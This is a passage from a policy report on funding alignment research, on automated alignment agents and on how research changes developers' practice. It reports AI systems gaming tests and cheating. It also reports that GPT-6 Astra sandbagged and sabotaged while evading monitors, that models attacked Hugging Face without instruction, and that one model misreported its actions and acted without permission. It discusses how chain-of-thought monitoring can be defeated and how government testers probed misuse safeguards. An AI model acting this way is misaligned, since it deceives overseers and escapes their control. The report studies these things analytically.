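| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Hiring |
| Computing for British universities | Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Announced in October |

OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution was worth $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At that exchange rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million. Resolution, which expects to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, has three times as much in firm funding. Resolution's full grant is worth about as much as the extra £120 million the British government is giving UK AISI for all its work.

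Even the larger grant is small compared with the companies' budgets. If the leading AI companies spend more than $133 million a day, as Air Street Press's comparison implies, they spend as much as the Alignment Project's whole budget in less than seven hours and as much as Resolution's grant in little more than a day. The comparison somewhat overstates the researchers' disadvantage, because most of them do not need to train enormous models. Resolution, for example, plans small and medium-sized experiments and no large training runs. But it also wants AI systems to do much of its research, and if that works, it expects to need at least ten times its initial funding target of $100 million to $150 million.

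### Slow grants and scarce researchers

Public grants take time. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, planned to notify successful applicants in November and announced the awards in February 2026. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation, but it was considering a single proposal from people with long records in the field. UK AISI had to compare hundreds, many from people it did not know. Its open competition also brought in economists and physicists whom a donor relying on its own contacts might never have met. A government that moved as fast as Coefficient Giving would probably lose some of that breadth.

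The short length of the grants is another difficulty. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, although other members of the coalition could support longer ones. A research group can run a set of experiments in six months, but would struggle to recruit someone and develop a new theory in that time. Applicants complained that having to start within two weeks of signing the agreement left no time to hire. UK AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetable, and that it would accept a later start if necessary.

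It also pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers if a project goes wrong. A large university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. Milestones also suit work whose steps are known in advance better than a search for new ideas.

The grants do little to train new researchers. They can pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. They also do not cover training, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already. Resolution also plans to hire people who need little supervision. It says the field lacks experienced researchers to found new organisations, and that its own recruitment may worsen the shortage. Some of the extra money may therefore only raise salaries or move people between employers.

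Universities and governments are at a disadvantage in that competition. The Alignment Project covers the salaries its host institutions pay, so a grant to a university normally pays researchers at university rates. Resolution pays well above the norm for universities and nonprofits but will not match the equity that frontier developers offer. UK AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving called the institute his favourite job so far, so pay is clearly not the only consideration. The loss of several members of one team shows how much a small public programme can depend on a few people.

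### Computing power and access to models

If UK AISI had divided Amazon's £5 million in computing credits equally among the 60 projects, each would have received about £83,000. That is enough for many experiments on existing models, but not for a university group to train a model comparable to a frontier model and study how misalignment develops.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, has since pledged to give British researchers $50 million worth of computing power a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. Each year's share is worth more than the whole Alignment Project. The pledge covers the safety of AI agents, the security of large models and robotics, so alignment researchers will get only part of it. They will also still need money for salaries.

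Access to the newest models is harder to buy. Credits let researchers send questions to a model that is already on sale, but some experiments require access to its internal computations or to a version the developer has not released. Resolution expects developers to keep some of their best models private for long periods. It thinks developers may refuse to share these models with outside groups that lack strong security, and in some cases may not be free to decide whether to share them. A university team with a £450,000 grant, the average in the first round, cannot spread the cost of good security over many projects as a large organisation can.

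UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, so even a government institute has no guaranteed access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them, and UK AISI disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology cannot assume such arrangements are permanent.

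These obstacles matter less for some kinds of research. Irving says he was wrong to think, when he left Google DeepMind, that the most useful safety research had to happen inside AI companies. Some work does need a company's models and computing power, but he argues that companies' safety teams try a fairly narrow range of approaches and that outsiders may find the ones that work. Research in mathematics, economics and learning theory needs relatively little access to those resources, and many of the Alignment Project's grants went to those fields.

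### Money from the companies

OpenAI says that its contribution to the Alignment Project does not affect which projects receive grants. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the money, and UK AISI's existing process selects the projects. That process allows individual funders to apply their own criteria, so its independence depends partly on their restraint. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or any other company has influenced which projects were chosen. The institute also considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, which is necessary in such a small field. Bengio, for instance, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the nonprofit he founded received one of the grants.

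Company money also helped to pay for proposals that the original £15 million could not cover. But it makes the programme less secure, because a company can decline to contribute to the next round. A company can also give credits for its own products when researchers would rather have cash. Whether such funding makes governments more reluctant to regulate is a separate question.

Philanthropy offers only partial independence from AI developers. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company, partly so they could speak out more easily if they found alignment harder than developers hoped. Their only funder for now is Coefficient Giving, but they expect much of the next wave of donations to the field to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who profit when Anthropic goes public, so this money too is tied to the developers' success.

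Britain's new programme on AI and biosecurity relies on companies even more heavily. The government is contributing £165 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits and access to their models.

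## Whether money can buy alignment progress in time

Even if a grant pays for research that nobody else would have done, it lowers the risk only if the research succeeds before developers build the systems that need it. Extra funding speeds up some kinds of research more than others.

### Work that can be divided and work that has to wait

Some alignment research is easy to divide among teams. If one team needs a hundred days to search a model for flaws, ten teams looking for different flaws may need little more than ten. Other research has to wait for an earlier result. A mathematician cannot prove that a training method is safe until somebody has defined "safe" precisely, and attempting the proof may show that the definition was wrong. Some experiments have to wait for more capable systems. Ten years ago, no amount of money could have paid for an experiment on how AI agents behave during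 a day-long research task, because no agent could carry out such a task.

When time is short, funders can still pay for more approaches at once. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued for this because existing teams might not have time to carry out their plans one after another. He also wanted approaches that would fail for different reasons. Suppose three safety methods each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 percent. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20 percent, in which case the second and third methods add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends favouring techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do.

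### Four times the staff or twice the time

Suppose that progress grows in proportion to time, but only with the square root of the number of researchers:

progress = years × √researchers

If annual progress is the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred researchers make 5 × 10 = 50 units of progress in five years. Four hundred make 5 × 20 = 100 units in the same period, as much as the original hundred would make in ten years. Quadrupling the staff therefore produces as much progress as doubling the time. The square root allows for people duplicating each other's work and spending more time on coordination as the field grows.

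This rule fits the eightfold figure in the forum essay *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*. If a delay doubles the time from five years to ten and the number of researchers from 100 to 200, the researchers produce about 141 units. Matching that in five years takes 800 researchers, eight times the original number.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root, and nobody has measured it for alignment research. Estimates from other fields vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers 0.75 for technology in the whole economy, but warns that this effect is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from about 0.4, estimated from work on the chess program Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35 because research labour grows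 less than proportionally with spending, which gives an exponent of 0.14 for money.

The table shows how much funding would match doubling the time available, if the delay brought in no extra researchers. It starts from the essay's figure of $0.2 billion a year.

| Assumption | Exponent | Increase needed | Spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap between researchers | 1 | 2 times | $0.4 billion |
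| Technology in the whole economy | 0.75 | 2.5 times | $0.5 billion |
| Square-root rule | 0.5 | 4 times | $0.8 billion |
| Stockfish | 0.4 | 5.7 times | $1.1 billion |
| *GATE*, for money | 0.14 | about 140 times | $28 billion |

If the last row held for alignment, research funding would be a very poor substitute for time. But alignment is a small, young field, and its early researchers may duplicate less of each other's work than people improving a mature chess program do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also points out that estimates for AI research come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they may overstate how much progress came from researchers rather than extra chips.

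Under the rule, staff can also replace time without limit. But if a solution takes three steps of two years each, and each step depends on the last, it takes six years whether there are ten researchers or ten thousand. A change of plan can use up more time, as when ARIA changed the course of Safeguarded AI. The rule can also underestimate the benefit of more staff. If one excellent idea would be enough, hiring many people to try different ideas could work better than a square root implies.

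Some years of delay are also more valuable than others. The essay allows that alignment work may become more productive as AI systems improve, and that regulation may slow development more in the early years than near the end. If so, researchers would have only weaker systems to study during much of the added time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers move twice as fast, they replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, which halves the time researchers have to use it for safety work. Grants cannot lengthen that time, but a limit on the pace of development could.

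### AI systems as alignment researchers

Automating alignment research could improve the returns on funding, because a funder can rent more computing power within days, whereas a new researcher needs years of training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early test in which nine copies of the company's model Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

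Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. In five more days, the copies of Claude raised this to 97 percent for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant.

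In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten known problems.

| Failure | Behaviour that the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions planted in a document or other data |
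| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Making statements under pressure that contradict the model's own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
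| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

For each failure, AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects methods that copy a stronger model or use the test data.
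3. Train a small, publicly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. A method that raises a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the results on all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or capacity to follow instructions.

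According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues then tested on models up to 4.7 times as large still worked.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of them probably lucky. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85 percent with the 20 percent that six human researchers' methods averaged. But the best human proposal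 did much better than that average, and Claude's best method beat that proposal by only 20 percent. Chen and colleagues think the comparison supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Excluding the chips for training, five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for eight hours.

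Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the study's most direct evidence that one generation of AI could help to align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same auditing tool used to measure its success, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

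The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because the agents had tests for every failure they fixed.

### Why checking becomes the constraint

If a research project takes 80 days to carry out and 20 days to check, AI that cuts the 80 days to almost nothing makes the project about five times as fast. Paying for more AI will not speed it up further unless checking gets faster too. Anthropic suggested in April that evaluating experiments could replace producing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. The August agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a person spending an hour on each would need 40 working weeks to read them all.

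Extra agents also duplicate work. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compares one automated laboratory with three running in parallel. The three reached the same milestones sooner, but they cost $280 instead of $92 and duplicated some work. In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point. In August, 98 percent of the methods proposed for sycophancy used one published technique.

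Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, usually an agent resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from a confirmed attempt to cheat. But the agents they caught were not trying hard to avoid detection, and harder tasks seem to produce more misconduct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

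Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research could mislead people even if no AI system deliberately sabotages it. Much alignment research has no clear way to check whether an answer is right. For example, researchers have to judge what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable successor. If people systematically misjudge such questions, training AI on their approval will favour the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

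The mistakes may also be linked. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be one in ten billion. If copies of the same AI wrote all ten and relied on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10 percent. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign could be a misaligned system already in use.

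Capability researchers have an easier task, because they can usually measure whether a new model performs better. The same automation could therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that AI's contribution to its own development is not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but appears to be growing. If alignment falls behind because its progress is harder to measure, buying more agents may do less good than paying for better tests, independent attempts to reproduce results, and people able to judge them.

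### When safety scores measure something else

Better scores on safety tests do not always mean better alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 chat models by general capability, using 12 ordinary tests, and checked how closely each safety test produced the same ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and zero means there is no relationship.

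The correlation with model capability was 81 percent for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 79 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment. A developer could raise either score by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. A public funder who rewarded those scores might pay for improvements that would have happened anyway. More capable models tended to do worse on other tests, such as resistance to sycophancy, where the correlation was minus 67 percent.

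Later studies of AI agents give little reason to expect more capable models to be safer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models did better at retail tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The relationship between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from minus 44 percent to minus 16 percent when they expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, so it may not be a general rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that the newer model was safer in five of nine product families and less safe in four. In the coding tests of *SABER* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm more often than its predecessor, probably because it got further with its tasks.

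*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than general capability improvements would predict. This strengthens the case for paying for safety research directly.

But a funder still needs a sound test. Wang and colleagues examined a test in which a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would outscore five of the 21 models they tested. The August study is less vulnerable to misleading scores because it compares the same model before and after training and uses several tests for each failure. However, it rejects only methods that lower general capability, so a method that made a model better at everything could still count as a safety gain.

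### Safety findings that speed up capability research

If a discovery brings a working alignment method forward by one year but dangerous systems forward by two, researchers have one year less to spare than they would have had without it.

Ren and colleagues find this overlap between alignment and capability research in work on supervising AI systems whose output people cannot fully judge. Scores on two data sets common in that research had correlations of 78 and 89 percent with general capability, and they argue that many of the methods are really ways to improve general performance. Anthropic hopes that better supervision methods could train automated researchers to evaluate work that is hard to check. Capability teams would presumably find such researchers useful too.

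Companies spend so much on capability research that a small public programme may hardly speed it up. A funder can reduce that risk further by avoiding work that companies would pay for anyway.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that alignment techniques for controlling AI behaviour more precisely may also make AI more useful to someone planning a catastrophe. It proposes that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. A public funder could make this assessment a condition of its grants.

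### Whether steady progress will be enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, is among the pessimists. In a passage quoted in the forum essay, he accepts that adding people should shorten the work, but "not necessarily very much, and not linearly". He thinks alignment needs deep conceptual work that may take one person years. If he is right, a late increase in funding could produce many useful small studies and still leave the central problem unsolved.

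Under the optimistic plan, researchers first make sure that a fairly weak AI system is aligned, then use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. Bowkis and colleagues trace versions of this plan to Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that the company later disbanded, and to the researchers Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. Anthropic calls the August results "early positive signals" that AI could soon take over some of the training that aligns models. This is a much weaker claim than saying the method will be enough for superhuman systems.

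Much depends on whether dangerous failures appear early enough for researchers to test for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, in which case their agents would have no test results to improve. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the problem about 99 percent of the time, but a product handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

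Current evidence favours the optimists on tasks where success is easy to measure, but it favours the pessimists on other tasks. METR's finding that AI models could not yet design useful evaluations supports the pessimists, because designing good tests is the work that the August study left to people. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who helped write the warning about automated alignment, still plan to have AI do much of the research at Resolution, so they evidently think the difficulties are worth trying to overcome.

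The two views call for different government spending. If steady experiments are enough, money for computing power and tests could produce results within months. If the hardest part is theory that takes many years, governments need to fund it long before anyone can show that it works, and extra time may help more than extra staff.

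## How research findings change what developers do

A successful alignment method lowers risk only if developers use it. Companies like to say they act on safety research, and government bodies like to say companies listen to them. Both benefit from making these claims, so the claims need checking against what the companies changed and why.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that research influenced a developer requires a finding, a later change in the developer's practice, and a reason to think the finding caused the change. Causation is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose a university group publishes a test for hidden goals in March, and a developer starts using a similar test in September. The developer might have done so without the university's paper, because its own staff were already working on the idea, a large customer had asked for such a test, or a new law required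 one.

Some details make it more believable that a research finding caused a developer to change something. A company that fixes the exact fault an outsider reported, a day after the report, was probably responding to it. A change that costs the company money is also stronger evidence than one that raises sales, because the prospect of sales would have been reason enough to make the change. Comparing developers that received a finding with others that did not would give stronger evidence still, but there are only a few frontier developers and they all read the same papers.

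Who paid for the research also matters to a government deciding how to spend its money. A government tester with access to an unreleased model can influence a company in ways that a professor with a grant cannot, so the success of one is weak evidence that the other would succeed. And any change in developers' behavior has to last, ideally until the dangerous systems arrive.

### Training on human feedback

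Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of alignment research becoming standard practice. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers correct this in three steps:

1. People compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer.
2. A second model learns to predict these preferences.
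3. The developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, an early language model, and described the results in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models followed instructions better, which made them both better aligned in an everyday sense and better products. A much smaller model is also cheaper to run.

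Adopting the method therefore nearly paid for itself, and OpenAI had good reason to fund the work without government help. The method was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed improvements to the scoring models among the company's main alignment measures.

This research certainly changed practice, but it is less clear whether safety researchers had to do it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online discussion that followed the launch of ChatGPT, a researcher who had worked on RLHF thought someone else would probably have developed it. He also thought that training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. A critic replied that human feedback had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The critic later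 cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without RLHF, because it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

The two also disagreed about the side effects. The researcher guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. If the researcher is right, a public grant for this work would have added little, because companies would soon have done it anyway. If the critic is right, a grant would have added more research but also sped up the race. *Notes on risk compensation* raises a related concern, that more reliable models may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

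### Faults that government testers found

Public money had a more direct effect when government staff tested the companies' systems. UK AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. When OpenAI and Anthropic first signed testing agreements with it, NIST already planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

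According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025), CAISI found two new security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI's staff at first thought nobody could exploit the faults, and discovered the danger only after further analysis. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

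From May 2025, UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the institute tried again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and further trained some of the programs that detect misuse.

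Both governments also tested Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses the testers found, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched individual faults, but one finding exposed a general weakness that led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards.

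This is strong evidence of influence. The reports described specific faults, and the companies fixed them, in OpenAI's case within a day. NIST says the companies made concrete improvements as a result of CAISI's work, and the companies agree. It is harder to judge how much safer the products became, because all the accounts come from the participants and none gives attackers' success rates before and after. UK AISI did conclude that OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse were substantially stronger by the end. By then, developing a general method of getting around them required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an attacker before the method was ready.

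Taxpayers paid the testers, while the companies paid for repairs and for giving the testers access. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the institute and met with it about once a week. These costs are modest for a large company, and a hijacked product would have cost far more. None of the reported repairs required a company to give up a profitable capability or delay a model for months.

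Repairs of this kind can last, although each new model needs fresh tests. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company checks its new model, GPT-6 Astra, against safeguard bypasses that testers had found earlier. The testers' access is less certain to last, because companies grant it voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that this access included tools and safeguard details that the companies do not make public.

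In another case, a government supplied knowledge that a company could not lawfully have collected itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Anthropic's models. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second check that looked at related conversations together identified them as harmless.

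Anthropic tested the nuclear weapons classifier on a percentage of its traffic and offered the approach to other developers through an industry body. The company is unlikely to have built the same classifier alone, so the government's contribution added something. The classifier was also easy to adopt, because few customers ask about nuclear weapons and it rarely interferes with innocent questions about them.

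This work concerned security and misuse, so a developer could make all these repairs and still have a misaligned model. Misaligned behaviour is often harder to demonstrate than a security fault, and there may be no patch for it.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Research on models' written reasoning is closer to the central problem of alignment. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An automated monitor can search this text for signs of a plan to cheat or do harm. METR found much of GPT-5's cheating this way.

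Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. On a sufficiently hard task, a model of the standard design has to write down intermediate results because it has no other way to carry a long series of steps forward. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write out its reasoning, but this is less dependable. Even on hard tasks, the model may leave out the part that would reveal misbehavior.

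Training can easily make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence. If an automated grader lowers the model's score whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work on the danger that such training makes the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, one of their co-authors, led that work. OpenAI keeps its automated graders from seeing the written reasoning so that they cannot reward a model for making it look innocent.

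It is unclear how much outside research contributed to this practice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company has worked to preserve this kind of monitoring since its first reasoning models, which came out before the 2025 paper. He is one of six OpenAI employees among the paper's authors. Six more worked at UK AISI, including Tomek Korbak, who led the paper with Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Public money therefore paid some of the authors' salaries, but the advice OpenAI followed came partly from its own employees.

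The paper also asked developers to measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. OpenAI did much of the measuring and publishing. It built a set of tests, added the results to the safety documents of several older models, and released test data and code so that other developers could report comparable figures. These steps closely match the paper's requests, and publishing results that may later look bad has no obvious commercial benefit.

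Making a model easier to monitor can take more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power for each answer, a difference OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. This is one form of the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. Developers who avoid grading a model's reasoning directly, to keep it easy to monitor, may also give up some safety, since Korbak and colleagues think such grading could plausibly make some models better aligned.

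At first the measurements were encouraging. OpenAI found that training at the scale it then used did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. A later article was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests with such instructions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal company tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The drop may mean that Astra behaves better, but if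 the flags depended partly on its written reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less.

Astra's design caused a separate dispute. An ordinary model passes information through all its layers, writes a piece of text, and starts again from that text. OpenAI built part of Astra to pass information through the same group of layers several times before writing anything, and nobody can read the steps in between. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that studies have found this can cut computing costs by 50 to 90 percent for the same performance. A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues had warned that designs with hidden reasoning could remove the benefit of monitoring.

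Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable. He also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to such designs. OpenAI has not blamed the design for Astra's results. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard, because OpenAI's restraint does not bind its rivals.

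OpenAI kept measuring how easily its models can be monitored, and the results got worse. Without the tests, the company might have missed the problem, and it still calls easy monitoring a core goal of its research. It released Astra anyway, and extended automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools. The research changed what OpenAI measures and publishes, but there is little sign that it could stop the release of a valuable model.

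### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. The pledge involved no public funding.

A company gives up almost nothing by pledging to pause until it has to keep the pledge, when it could lose months of progress. A study of adoption in 2025 would reasonably have counted the pledge as a success, even though the company had not yet done what mattered, which was to stop when its safeguards fell short. A funder that wants to know whether developers have adopted a finding should therefore look at what they have already spent or given up to act on it.

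Anthropic has since decided to delay training new frontier models by six weeks. The company says in InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Although Anthropic abandoned the pledge, it is evidently still willing to accept some delay, and it now decides each time whether to wait.

### The accidents and pauses of 2026

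In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. The response was larger and faster than anything that had followed a research paper. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the stopped work case by case before letting it resume.

OpenAI made several decisions of this kind over the next few months, and not all of them followed accidents.

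| What happened | Type of evidence | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked Hugging Face in July | Accident | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| Early results in August suggested that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Test | Required stricter isolation, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| An agent in training reached a public chatbot in September | Accident | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
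| GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in alignment tests in September | Test | Cancelled the model's release |

In August, OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It gave both the attack and the early results on Astra as reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

These measures were expensive, whereas most of the earlier changes had either improved the product or cost little. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

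The accident led OpenAI to extend its monitoring. Korbak and colleagues had recommended investing in monitoring a year before the attack, and OpenAI already monitored the work it considered most dangerous. After the attack, it required monitoring for all evaluations involving tools, and for one major type of training involving tools, once a model reached a certain level of ability. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

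Although an accident can persuade a company to act, OpenAI could extend monitoring within weeks only because the basic methods already existed. Research also helped people understand the accident. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what they had done at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test alone can stop the release of a frontier model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI found these alignment failures before the public could use the model.

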